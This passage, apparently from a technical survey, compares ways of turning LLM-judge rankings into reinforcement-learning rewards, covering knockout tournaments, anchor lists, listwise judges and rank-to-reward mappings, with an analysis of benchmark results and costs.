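*Tournament-GRPO*, by Yang and colleagues, gives a response a point for each match it wins. It uses no seeding, and reduces the effect of chance pairings by shuffling the responses before each round and adding up the points from several tournaments.

A single tournament gives a very coarse reward. The champion gets 3 points, the runner-up 2, the losing semi-finalists 1 each and the other four responses 0. If the judge is consistent, the second-best response gets 0 points one time in seven. With three tournaments, its total is 0 only one time in 343.

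More tournaments bring the totals closer to their expected values, but these are not evenly spaced. If $b$ of a response's seven siblings are worse than it, its expected number of points per tournament is

$$\frac{b}{7}+\frac{\binom{b}{3}}{35}+\mathbf{1}[b=7]$$

The first term is the chance of winning the first match. The second is the chance of winning the first two, which requires the other three responses in the same half of the bracket to be worse. From best to worst, the expected scores are 3, 1.43, 1, 0.69, 0.46, 0.29, 0.14 and 0 points, whereas a round robin would give 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. Repeated tournaments therefore put far more weight on finishing first than a round robin does, so they are not just a way to approximate one with fewer calls.

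Yang and colleagues also tried having the judge read four responses at a time and pick the best two, which reduces a tournament from seven calls to three. The table gives scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports, after the first and second passes through the training data. The untrained policy scored 32.13. A policy trained on round-robin win rates scored 46.25 after the first pass and 50.57 after the second.

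| Tournaments per group | Pairs, first pass | Pairs, second pass | Fours, first pass | Fours, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

With pairs, three tournaments gave the best result after the first pass but the worst after the second, when the score was 47.81, compared with 55.04 for four tournaments. If repetition only removed noise, scores should instead rise with the number of tournaments and then level off. Yang and colleagues suggest that the best design changes during training, with pairwise knockouts suiting the early stage, when some responses are clearly bad, and groups of four suiting the later stage, when the responses are closer in quality.

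Chance explains the differences in the table at least as well, because each setting had only one training run. After the second pass, the ten tournament settings average 51.8, with a standard deviation of 3.1. If the settings made no difference and scores varied this much by chance, the best of ten would typically be almost 5 points above the average. The actual best, 55.09, is 3.3 points above it. The paper's headline improvement of 4.52 points is the gap between this best setting and the single round-robin run. The average tournament setting beat the round robin by only 1.2 points.

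Some evidence suggests that repeating the tournament helps in longer runs. By the end of a third pass, the pairwise version had reached 51.91 with one tournament, 54.46 with four and 55.34 with eight, though each of these scores also comes from a single run.

### Sorting new responses with old ones

Both kinds of tournament discard their results after one update, although the judge may see similar responses to the same prompt later in training. *RankBuffer* stores some earlier responses as anchors. These anchors help to sort the group but, unlike those in *RRC*, don't set the reward.

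For each prompt, the program keeps a list of anchors in order of quality. It shows the judge the whole list and one new response, and the judge returns the position where that response belongs. Four anchors create five possible positions, from below the worst anchor to above the best. If several responses get the same position, the judge orders them in one more call, without the anchors. The program then joins these local rankings into a ranking of the whole group.

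Suppose one response lands between the first and second anchors, two between the second and third, three between the third and fourth, and two above the fourth. Three intervals need a local ranking, so the group takes 11 calls. After each group, the program updates the list using three rules.

1. If any responses fall outside the list, the worst of those below it or the best of those above it becomes the new end of the list. Each end can grow by at most one anchor per pass through the data.
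2. If at least three responses land between two neighbouring anchors, the middle one becomes an anchor.
3. If no response has landed next to an anchor for three passes, the program removes it. The anchors at the two ends always stay.

In the example, the best response becomes the new top anchor and the middle of the three becomes another anchor, so the list of anchors grows from four to six.

The experiments used 1,000 prompts from Nectar, a public data set with seven ranked answers to each prompt, and took four of each prompt's answers as its first anchors. Training made four passes through the prompts, so each list was used to sort only four groups. The average list grew from 4 to 7.5 anchors during training, mostly with better responses. This approach needs prompts that come up more than once, because a prompt that appears only once has nothing to reuse except the initial answers.

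The table compares *RankBuffer* with several variants. The average covers four chat and writing benchmarks, and the token counts include all of the judge's input and output during training.

| Variant | Average score | Judge tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors from Nectar, updated | 57.27 | 88.8 |
| Anchors from Nectar, frozen after the first pass | 55.01 | 68.0 |
| Anchors from the policy, updated | 55.34 | 76.5 |
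| Anchors from the policy, frozen after the first pass | 56.54 | 60.7 |
| Anchors from Nectar, no local ranking | 54.34 | 74.1 |

*RankBuffer* cites the first two rows as evidence for updating the list, since updating raised the average by 2.26 points. But updating lowered the average by 1.20 points when the initial anchors came from the policy's own first group of responses. The paper suggests that the policy's responses can make a good fixed scale. That may be true, but the two results together give little reason to think the update rules matter much.

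A frozen list of anchors should do little harm, because the reward depends only on a response's rank within its group. If the policy improves until all eight responses beat every anchor, they all land in the top interval, and the judge ranks them against each other within that interval. If the anchors set the reward directly, as in *RRC*, all eight would get the same reward.

The averages show no clear pattern with the number of initial anchors either. When the initial anchors came from Nectar, the averages were 56.10, 57.27 and 56.40 with two, four and seven anchors. When they came from the policy's responses, the averages were 55.72, 55.34 and 57.24. Letting a language model choose the anchors after each group, instead of using the three rules, gave an average of 56.60 and used more tokens.

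Local ranking seems more important. Without it, responses in the same interval share a rank, and the average fell by 2.93 points, probably because most responses landed in one or two crowded intervals where the anchors couldn't separate them. The full method made about 5,900 more calls for 4,000 groups than the version without local ranking, or about 1.5 local rankings per group. If responses had spread evenly over the intervals, more than two intervals per group would have needed local ranking.

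In another test, the judge saw only the anchors' labels in order, without their text. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped from 82.80% to 51.93%. The local ranking step was unchanged, but it can't correct a bad insertion, so if the judge puts the best response two intervals too low, it stays there.

### Comparing neighbours in a ring

*Nemotron 3 Nano* describes an even simpler schedule. NVIDIA arranges the 16 responses to a prompt in a ring, and the judge compares each response with the next one. This takes 16 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each response appears once in first position and once in second, so the schedule balances position bias without doubling the number of calls.

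Wins and losses alone would be too coarse for this schedule. In a randomly arranged ring, each response has a one in three chance of being better than both its neighbours and so winning both its comparisons. Even with a perfect judge, about five of the 16 responses would have two wins, and win counts could not show which of them was best.

NVIDIA therefore uses the judge's helpfulness scores. The judge scores each response twice, each time alongside a different response to the same prompt. NVIDIA uses the ranking score to break any ties, as described earlier, and then averages each response's two scores to get its base reward. It then adjusts this reward to favour shorter responses.

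The choice of neighbours can still change the result. Suppose response B gets a helpfulness score of 4 in both comparisons. In one, its neighbour also gets a 4 and the ranking score of 2 favours the neighbour, so the tie-breaker lowers B's score to 2.5 and its base reward to 3.25. A response with scores of 4 and 3 and no ties gets 3.5, although the judge never gave it a higher helpfulness score than B. With a different neighbour, B might have kept its 4.

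*Nemotron 3 Nano* points out that the ring still connects all the responses in a comparison graph. That would matter if NVIDIA fitted hidden scores to the comparisons, but averaging two scores doesn't pass any information around the ring. Fitting scores to the margins wouldn't work well either, because errors build up along the chain. If each margin has an error variance of $v$, the least-squares estimate of the difference between two responses $d$ places apart has a variance of

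$$v\,\frac{d(N-d)}{N}$$

If each comparison has variance $v$, the estimated difference between two responses on opposite sides of a ring of 16 has variance $4v$. In a round robin, the variance is $2v/N$ for every pair, or $v/8$ with 16 responses. The ring uses 16 comparisons instead of 120, but its variance for the most distant pairs is 32 times as large.

NVIDIA has since used two other schedules. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) combines scores in the same way but compares all pairs to get high-quality training signals. Each response's average then covers all the other responses to the same prompt, so it depends much less on which responses happen to be its neighbours.

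*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) replaces the ring with a single opponent. The judge compares every response to a prompt with the same stored answer from Gemma 4 31B-it, a strong open model. This takes one comparison per response, as the ring does, but no response gains or loses from having a different opponent than the others. The reward is the mean of the scores for several criteria, so unlike a win-or-loss reward, it can differ between responses that all beat the stored answer.

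### Calls, tokens and hours

The number of calls is only a rough measure of compute, because some calls have much longer inputs than others. *RankBuffer* compares several schedules with the same policy, judge and prompts, and counts both calls and tokens. The table's calls per group are totals divided by the 4,000 groups in training. Some are slightly below the planned numbers because the totals exclude failed judge requests.

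| Method | Calls per group of eight | Judge tokens (millions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin, win counts, as in *RRC* | 26.0 | 200.8 | 57.71 |
| Round robin, win rates converted to ranks | 25.8 | 188.3 | 56.38 |
| Seeded elimination in both orders, as in *ArenaRL* | 25.3 | 154.9 | 57.47 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 21.0 | 157.3 | 56.82 |
| Seven fixed anchors, as in *RRC* | 54.7 | 200.8 | 51.61 |
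| *RankBuffer* | 9.2 | 88.8 | 57.27 |

*RankBuffer* made 65% fewer calls than the round robin from *RRC* but used only 56% fewer tokens, because the judge reads the whole list of anchors at every insertion. Pointwise grading with GRPO took 7.8 calls per group and 25.0 million tokens. *RankBuffer* made a similar number of calls but used about 3.5 times as many tokens.

The table's token count for the fixed anchors is probably wrong. The paper lists 200,817,235 tokens for both the round robin and the fixed anchors, although the anchors took twice as many calls. That is about 1,930 tokens per call for the round robin, close to the 1,830 for the other round robin, but only 920 for the anchors. An error in the anchors' count would not affect the comparison between *RankBuffer* and the round robin.

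Apart from the fixed anchors, which I exclude here, the methods have similar average scores. The two round robins make the same comparisons and differ mainly in how they treat ties, but their averages are 1.33 points apart. The remaining methods fall between them, so these results give no reason to prefer one of these schedules over another on quality.

The fixed-anchor method scored about 5 to 6 points lower than the other methods. Its anchors were the seven Nectar answers, not samples from a reference policy as in *RRC*, and for many prompts the policy soon wrote better responses than the best anchor. Its responses would then have beaten most or all of the anchors and received similar rewards. *RankBuffer* started from four of the same seven answers and did not have this problem, even when its list was frozen after the first pass.

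Training time doesn't closely follow the number of judge calls. Yang and colleagues report 59.7 hours with one tournament per group (seven calls), 73.1 hours with four tournaments (28 calls), and 88.6 hours with a round robin (also 28 calls). Pointwise methods averaged 11.5 hours. Going from one tournament to four added only about 13 hours, so most of the gap between tournaments and pointwise grading must have another cause. Reading two long reports per call takes time, and each round of a tournament has to wait for the previous one. The total also includes the time the policy spends searching and writing, which can grow as it learns to produce longer reports.

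Developers can also make each call faster. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA retrained its judge with a penalty for long reasoning and used multi-token prediction, which speeds up generation by predicting several tokens at a time. NVIDIA says that together these changes made training substantially faster. Both would work with any of these schedules, including a full round robin.

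## Can the judge rank the whole group at once?

A listwise judge can rank a whole group of responses in one call, with a verdict such as B>D>A>C. A program then turns the positions into numbers, for example 4 for B, 3 for D, 2 for A and 1 for C.

Ranking the whole group at once saves a lot of reading. If eight responses have 1,000 tokens each, the judge reads 56,000 tokens of responses over the 28 calls of a round robin, but only 8,000 in a single listwise call. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* points out that listwise ranking also gives the judge the most context. But the prompt can get very long (eight research reports of 10,000 tokens each need at least 80,000 tokens), and there are no other verdicts to average out a mistake.

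### Listwise judging without special training

*RMGAP* tested general-purpose models as listwise judges. It has 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in style. One set includes a terse legal definition of armed robbery and a chatty explanation of it. Each response comes with a request that only it suits, worded three different ways. The table gives percentages.

| Judge | Format | Pairs in the right order | Right response ranked first | Same order for all three wordings |
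|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | pointwise | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | listwise | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | pointwise | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | listwise | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | scalar model | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |

Both large models were more accurate when they saw all four responses together. Some of the gain comes from avoiding ties, because the benchmark counts a pair as wrong if both responses get the same grade. Even with listwise judging, a 235-billion-parameter model only matched an 8-billion-parameter scalar model.

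The listwise scores in the last column are low, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored just 1.6%. *RMGAP* attributes this to the difficulty of choosing among 24 possible orders in one pass. But the measure is also very strict. Only one response suits each request, so there may be no right order for the other three. A judge that always put the right response first and ordered the rest at random would give the same order for all three wordings only one time in 36, or 2.8%.

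An arbitrary order still affects training. If three of four responses are equally unsuitable, a forced ranking gives one of them an advantage of 0.45 and another −1.34. If the judge could declare a three-way tie, each of the three would get −0.58 and the winner would get 1.73.

### A judge trained to compare translations

In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a listwise judge for machine translation. The judge reads a source sentence and up to four translations, compares the translations in writing, then ranks them, with ties allowed (as in A > B = C), and scores each one. The scores serve as the rewards, so the judge also sets the spacing between ranks.

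One of their examples shows why comparison can help. A Chinese restaurant notice advertises a "seven-five discount", which means customers pay 75% of the price. One translation says "75% off" and another says "25% off". DeepSeek-R1 gave both 10 points when it graded them separately, but when it saw them together, it gave the first 1 and the second 10.

To train their own judge, Yang and colleagues collected about 18,800 Chinese-English examples with two to four translations each. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked and scored them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Gemini's answers, then used reinforcement learning to improve its rankings. The first part of the judge's reward is the share of pairs that it orders correctly:

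$$R_{\text{acc}}=\frac{1}{\binom{G}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sgn}(r_i-r_j)=\operatorname{sgn}(q_i-q_j)\big]$$

Here $G$ is the number of translations, $r_i$ is the judge's score for translation $i$, and $q_i$ is Gemini's. The sign function is 0 for a tie, so the judge has to predict ties too.

The second part rewards accurate gaps between scores. A pair earns 1 if the judge's gap matches Gemini's, 0.6 if it is off by one point, 0.2 if it is off by two and 0 otherwise. The program averages these values over all pairs and adds the result to $R_{\text{acc}}$. If the judge's written ordering contradicts its scores, the whole reward is zero.

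Suppose Gemini's scores are 8, 6 and 6, and the judge's are 7, 6 and 5. The judge orders two of the three pairs correctly, which earns 0.67. The gaps earn 0.6, 1 and 0.6, an average of 0.73, so the total is 1.40 out of 2.

The next table shows the percentage of pairs that each judge ordered correctly. The first column of results is an average over five sets of human-rated translations, with two to four translations per source text. The second is for Seed-X-Challenge, a test built on idioms, slang and technical terms, where the correct order puts an expert's translation above a machine's.

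| Judge | Sees the translations | Human-rated groups | Seed-X-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 39.1 | 44.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | separately | 57.2 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | together | 66.4 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | separately | 52.6 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | together | 64.9 | 81.8 |
| Trained 7B judge | separately | 50.6 | 38.4 |
| Trained 7B judge | together | 62.5 | 73.9 |
| Trained 7B scalar model | separately | 62.8 | 58.8 |

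Every judge that writes its reasoning did better when it saw the translations together. Ties again explain part of the gap, since judges often gave several translations the maximum score. Depending on the test set, Gemini gave the maximum score to 28% to 64% of translations when it graded them separately, and 22% to 40% when it graded them together.

The trained listwise judge's overall lead over the scalar model comes entirely from Seed-X-Challenge, which has only two translations per source. On larger groups, the judge and the scalar model were equally accurate. These results are therefore good evidence for showing a judge the alternatives, but not for having it rank a whole group instead of comparing pairs.

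Yang and colleagues included one pairwise model, MT-Ranker, and used Elo ratings to combine its verdicts into rankings of larger groups. It scored 54.0% on the human-rated groups and 65.7% on Seed-X-Challenge. They conclude that combining pairwise verdicts can't fully recover the information available to a listwise judge. However, MT-Ranker doesn't write out its reasoning and wasn't trained on the same rankings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

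### Using the translation judge for training

Yang and colleagues then trained a translation policy, also based on Qwen2.5-7B, on about 150,000 examples in ten languages. The policy wrote four translations per sentence, the most that the judge had seen in training. The table shows the scores out of 100 that gpt-oss-120b gave the resulting translations, with a human translation for reference.

| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages | Seed-X-Challenge, English to Chinese |
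|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 | 74.3 |
| BLEURT, a metric that uses human translations | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 | 81.9 |
| Scalar model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Judge grading separately | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 | 46.4 |
| Listwise judge | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 84.4 |

(The 83.9 is identical to two decimal places to the score that DeepSeek-R1 gave the same policy in another table, so it may be a copying error.)

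The judge that graded translations separately caused the policy to collapse into answering in English whatever the target language. The listwise judge had also trained only on Chinese and English, but it avoided this failure, probably because an English answer stands out beside one in the right language. If all four translations in a group were in English, the best of them could still get a positive advantage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a relative ranking can reward the best of a bad group.

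The scalar model's poor results depended on the policy. The policy in the table reasons before it translates, and its initial fine-tuning covered only Chinese and English. With a policy that translated directly and had been trained on all the languages, the scalar model came within 0.7 points of the listwise judge on the three standard tests. Grading responses separately still led to a collapse, with a score of 7.1 on the seven other languages.

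### Choosing an ordering without writing

A listwise reward model can rank responses without generating text. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) add a classification head to a language model, which reads four responses and predicts their order. Each possible order is a class, so four responses need a manageable 24 classes, while eight would need 40,320.

The mathematics version of the ranking model is Qwen2.5-7B trained on 25,000 examples in which correct responses always rank above incorrect ones. A scalar reward model orders responses that are equally correct. If it scores an incorrect response above a correct one, a stronger language model ranks the responses instead. The ranking model therefore learns much of its ordering from a scalar model.

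Their method for turning ranks into rewards is called Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR). For tasks without checkable answers, a response with rank $k_i$, where 1 is best and $k_{\max}$ is worst, gets

$$r_i=\frac{k_{\max}-k_i}{k_{\max}-1}$$

Four responses get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which produce the same GRPO advantages as 4, 3, 2 and 1.

For tasks with checkable answers, the rank only adds a bonus to the correctness score $c_i$, which is 1 or 0:

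$$r_i=c_i+\tau\tanh\Big(\frac{k_{\max}}{k_i}-1\Big)$$

With their setting of $\tau=0.1$, the bonus is always below 0.1, so an incorrect response can't get a higher reward than a correct one. The bonus matters most when the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong, because ordinary GRPO learns nothing from those groups. Late in one of their GRPO runs, fewer than 40% of groups had both right and wrong answers.

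If all four responses in a group are correct, their rewards are about 1.100, 1.076, 1.032 and 1.000. GRPO turns these small differences into advantages of 1.23, 0.63, −0.51 and −1.35, which would discourage two correct answers. Niu and colleagues therefore don't let a correct response's advantage fall below −0.001 or an incorrect one's rise above 0.001. Training on an all-correct group then reinforces the better answers and leaves the others almost unchanged.

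The final ranks also depend on length. The program sorts responses by correctness, then puts shorter correct responses first, in steps of 2,048 tokens. The ranking model only orders responses that these rules leave tied. It also ranks each group of eight as two sets of four and never compares responses across the sets. The best two responses fall in the same set three times in seven. When that happens and correctness and length don't separate the responses, the second-best of the eight ranks below the winner of the other set, which is at best the third-best response.

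On eight mathematics tests, RLRR with the correctness bonus raised the average from GRPO's 53.4% to 55.4% for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 62.9% to 65.9% for one with 8 billion. But a control run suggests that the ranking model contributed little. On four tests, GRPO averaged 36.3%, a version of RLRR that ordered equally correct responses at random averaged 37.5%, and RLRR with the ranking model averaged 38.0%.

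The limits on advantages may explain why random ranks helped. If the control run kept those limits, training would still reinforce some randomly chosen answers in an all-correct group. With 16 responses per prompt, RLRR no longer beat GRPO, and both averaged 55.4% on the eight tests. Larger groups are more likely to contain both right and wrong answers, so GRPO can learn from more of them.

The results on writing were much stronger. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B scored 70.9 on WritingBench. Training with two scalar models raised this to 72.9 and 73.1, or to 73.6 and 74.7 when the program converted their scores to ranks. Training with the ranking model raised it to 81.3. Most of the gain came with the change of model, as it did in *Pref-GRPO*. The ranking model had been trained on lists of responses by language models of different sizes, while the scalar models were existing ones.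 A scalar model trained on the same lists would have shown how much it mattered that the judge ranked responses instead of scoring them.

### What can go wrong with a list

A judge that writes out its ordering can omit a response or list one twice. *RankBuffer* uses listwise judging for its local rankings, and its prompt requires every candidate's ID to appear exactly once. A program can check the output and query the judge again, but it needs a fallback if the judge keeps failing. If the judge returns B>D>A, putting the missing C last gives it an advantage of −1.34 because of the judge's formatting error. Giving C the average of the other three rewards instead makes its advantage zero.

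The order in which the prompt presents the responses can also affect the ranking. Shuffling them keeps the same response from always getting a favored position, but each ranking still contains the error. Judging a pair in both orders takes only two calls, while putting each of eight responses in every position once takes eight. The program can then average each response's ranks, which also brings the scores of similarly good responses closer together. But the judge reads 64 responses over those eight calls, compared with 56 for a round robin, so ranking the whole list no longer reduces the amount of reading.

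In a round robin, adding C to the group can change how many wins A and B have, but not the verdict on A against B. When the judge ranks the whole group in one list, adding C can also change which of A and B it prefers. Yang and colleagues see this influence as partly an advantage, because the judge can concentrate on style when all the translations are accurate and on errors when some are not. For example, Gemini gave three translations of a headline 10 points each when it graded them separately, but 10, 9 and 8 when it compared their choice of words.

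A third response may change how the judge orders the other two. If C is unusually thorough, the judge may give more weight to completeness and move a long response A above a concise response B. Neither *GRRM* nor *RMGAP* measures how often such reversals happen. A developer could measure this by removing each response in turn and having the judge rank the rest again. With four responses, this takes four extra calls and tests each pair twice. Counting cycles, as one can to check consistency in a round robin, doesn't work here because a single ordering can't contain any.

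Accuracy may also fall as lists get longer. Yang and colleagues warn that their judge may become less accurate on groups much larger than those it was trained on, but they don't test this. Niu and colleagues avoid long lists when choosing the best of 16 responses by having their model rank four sets of four, then rank the four winners.

*Tournament-GRPO* comes closer to comparing pairs with short lists directly, because its judge read research reports either two or four at a time. After the second pass through the data, the policies averaged 52.0 with pairs and 51.6 with groups of four over the five tournament settings.

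## Which number should each rank receive?

A ranking doesn't specify how much the reward should differ between ranks, so a developer has to choose a reward for each one. These choices determine whether training mainly reinforces the best response, mainly discourages the worst, or gives the same increase in reward for every step up the ranking.

### Formulas in use

Most ranking methods space the values evenly. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues number the places from 0 for the best response to $N-1$ for the worst, whichever tournament produced the order, and set

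$$r_i = 1-\frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}$$

*RankBuffer* numbers them the other way, from $q_i=0$ for the worst to $q_i=N-1$ for the best, and sets

$$r_i = -1+\frac{2q_i}{N-1}$$

Each of these rewards is twice the *ArenaRL* reward minus 1, and GRPO's rescaling removes that difference when these rewards are used alone. The wider range matters only because *RankBuffer* adds a separate reward for correct formatting, which has less weight relative to the larger rank rewards.

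*Tournament-GRPO* uses points instead of places. Yang and colleagues rescale each response's total over all the tournaments, $s_i$, to run from 0 to 1 within its group:

$$r_i=\frac{s_i-s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}}-s_{\text{low}}+\epsilon}$$

Here $s_{\text{low}}$ and $s_{\text{high}}$ are the group's lowest and highest totals, and $\epsilon$ is again a tiny constant. Totals of 7, 5, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 from three tournaments become 1, 0.71, 0.43, 0.43, 0.29, 0.14, 0 and 0. If the judge is consistent, the best response wins every tournament and the worst loses its first match in each, so the formula divides each total by the highest possible total.

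Yang and colleagues mention that extra points for later rounds would put more emphasis on late wins, but they kept the weights equal to avoid adding a setting that might interact with the rest of the design. Even with equal weights, their variant with four responses per comparison has a different reward curve. The judge picks two of every four, and the tournament ends when two responses remain. If the judge is consistent, these are always the best two of the eight, so they get equal rewards however many tournaments the program runs.

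The most top-heavy choice gives the winner 1 and every other response 0. The tanh bonus that Niu and colleagues use in RLRR instead barely separates the top two responses and spreads out the lower ones. For a list of eight, it would give 1.00, 1.00, 0.93, 0.76, 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 and 0.

### An older answer from evolution strategies

Researchers in black-box optimisation faced the same question long before anyone trained language models on rankings. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, describe algorithms that look for the best input to a function without knowing its formula. The algorithm draws $\lambda$ candidates $z_k$ from a probability distribution $\pi(z\mid\theta)$, evaluates them, and shifts the distribution towards the better ones, using the gradient

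$$\sum_{k=1}^{\lambda}u_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(z_k\mid\theta)$$

Apart from details such as clipping, GRPO learns from a freshly sampled group in the same way, with responses in place of candidates and the advantage in place of the utility $u_k$.

The utilities depend only on rank. Any change to the function that preserves the order of the candidates, such as squaring positive values, therefore leaves the search unchanged. For the $k$-th best candidate,

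$$u_k=\frac{\max\big(0,\;\log(\frac{\lambda}{2}+1)-\log k\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{\lambda}\max\big(0,\;\log(\frac{\lambda}{2}+1)-\log j\big)}-\frac1\lambda$$

With eight candidates, the fraction gives the best one 49% of the total weight, the next three 28%, 16% and 7%, and the bottom four nothing. Subtracting 1/8 from each candidate's share makes the utilities add up to zero. Only the top three candidates then have positive utilities, and fifth place gets the same utility as last.

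*Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) uses a simpler curve. It scales the ranks to run from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best, then gives a candidate with scaled rank *r* a value of 2*r* − 1 if it is in the upper half and 0 if it is in the lower half. These are *RankBuffer*'s values with the negative ones replaced by zero.

The table shows the rewards each mapping gives a group of eight responses. The knockout column shows averages over many tournaments with a consistent judge.

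| Place | Even, 1 to 0 | Even, 1 to −1 | Knockout points | Winner only | Upper half only | Logarithmic utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| 5 | 0.43 | −0.14 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.13 |
| 6 | 0.29 | −0.43 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.13 |
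| 7 | 0.14 | −0.71 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.13 |
| 8 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.13 |

Developers can also make the logarithmic formula more or less top-heavy. *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods* (2019) replaces $\lambda/2$ with $\lambda/\nu$, where $\nu$ is an adjustable setting. With $\nu=2$, the bottom half of the candidates share one value, as above. In a group of eight, $\nu=4$ places only the top two above the rest, and $\nu=8$ gives the winner-only mapping, shifted so the values sum to zero.

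### What a mapping rewards on average

A response's place depends partly on luck, because it depends on which siblings the policy happens to write. Averaging over the siblings shows what a mapping really rewards. Suppose the judge is consistent and a response has quantile $F$, so it beats a random response from the current policy with probability $F$. Its $N-1$ siblings are independent samples, so the number it beats follows a binomial distribution. If $v_b$ is the value for beating $b$ siblings, the expected reward is

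$$g(F)=\sum_{b=0}^{N-1}v_b\binom{N-1}{b}F^b(1-F)^{N-1-b}$$

With evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, $v_b=b/(N-1)$. A response beats $(N-1)F$ siblings on average, so $g(F)=F$, the chance of beating one random sibling. With the winner-only mapping, only the $b=N-1$ term remains, so $g(F)=F^{N-1}$, the chance of beating all of them.

(If the reward depends on the win count instead of the place, the judge doesn't have to be consistent. The win count is still binomial as long as its errors are independent from one comparison to the next.)

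A knockout tournament among eight responses lies in between. A response must be better than one sibling to win its first match, three to win two matches and all seven to win the tournament, so its expected reward is $(F+F^3+F^7)/3$. Extra points for later rounds would shift weight from $F$ to $F^7$, and awarding points only for winning the final would give the winner-only mapping.

The next table gives the expected reward for responses at four quantiles. I shifted and rescaled the logarithmic utilities to run from 0 to 1 so that the rows are comparable.

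| Mapping, group of eight | $F=0.25$ | $F=0.5$ | $F=0.75$ | $F=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Knockout points | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Upper half only | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Logarithmic utilities | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Winner only | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.48 |

With even spacing, moving from the 25th percentile to the median raises the reward as much as moving from the median to the 75th. The winner-only mapping gives almost nothing for the first move, so it does little to teach a policy to stop writing its worst responses. The winner-only reward is also noisier. For a response at the 90th percentile, random sampling of its siblings gives the reward a standard deviation of 0.50, compared with 0.11 for even spacing.

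Increasing the group size also makes evenly spaced rewards a more precise measure of the same quantity, but it changes what winner-only values reward. A response at the 90th percentile ranks first 48% of the time in a group of eight, 21% in a group of 16 and 0.1% in a group of 64. With winner-only values, a developer who increases the group size to reduce noise would also make the reward much stricter.

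### Where a fixed reward leads

The expected reward describes the direction of one update. With a KL penalty and a reward that stays fixed during training, it is also possible to work out where training should end. The policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Define a new policy by multiplying each response's probability under the reference policy by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescaling:

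$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The term with $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

The sum $Z$ runs over every possible response, which normally makes it impossible to calculate. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), estimate that with $\beta=0.1$ and normally distributed rewards, a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples. Their solution is to replace the reward with its quantile $t$ under the reference policy. A tenth of the reference policy's responses lie in its top tenth, a tenth in the next tenth, and so on, so the quantiles are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the original rewards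 looked like. If the reward is $f(t)$, the quantiles of the best policy's responses have the density

$$p(t)=\frac{e^{f(t)/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{f(s)/\beta}\,ds}$$

With evenly spaced rewards, $f(t)=t$, the integral is $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$ and the density rises exponentially with the quantile, which is known as exponential tilting. With $\beta=0.1$, only responses above the 77th percentile become more likely than under the reference policy, and those at the very top become ten times as likely. GRPO raises the probability of every response that ranks above its group's average, so a response at the 60th percentile may gain probability early in training and lose it later.

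The reward $f(t)=\log t$ leads to

$$p(t)=\Big(1+\frac1\beta\Big)\,t^{1/\beta}$$

Best-of-$N$ sampling also produces this distribution. The reference policy writes $N$ responses and a program keeps the best one. All $N$ fall below quantile $t$ with probability $t^N$, so the best has density $Nt^{N-1}$. The two densities are the same when $\beta=1/(N-1)$. For example, a log-quantile reward with $\beta=1/3$ trains a policy whose single responses are as good as the best of four from the reference policy.

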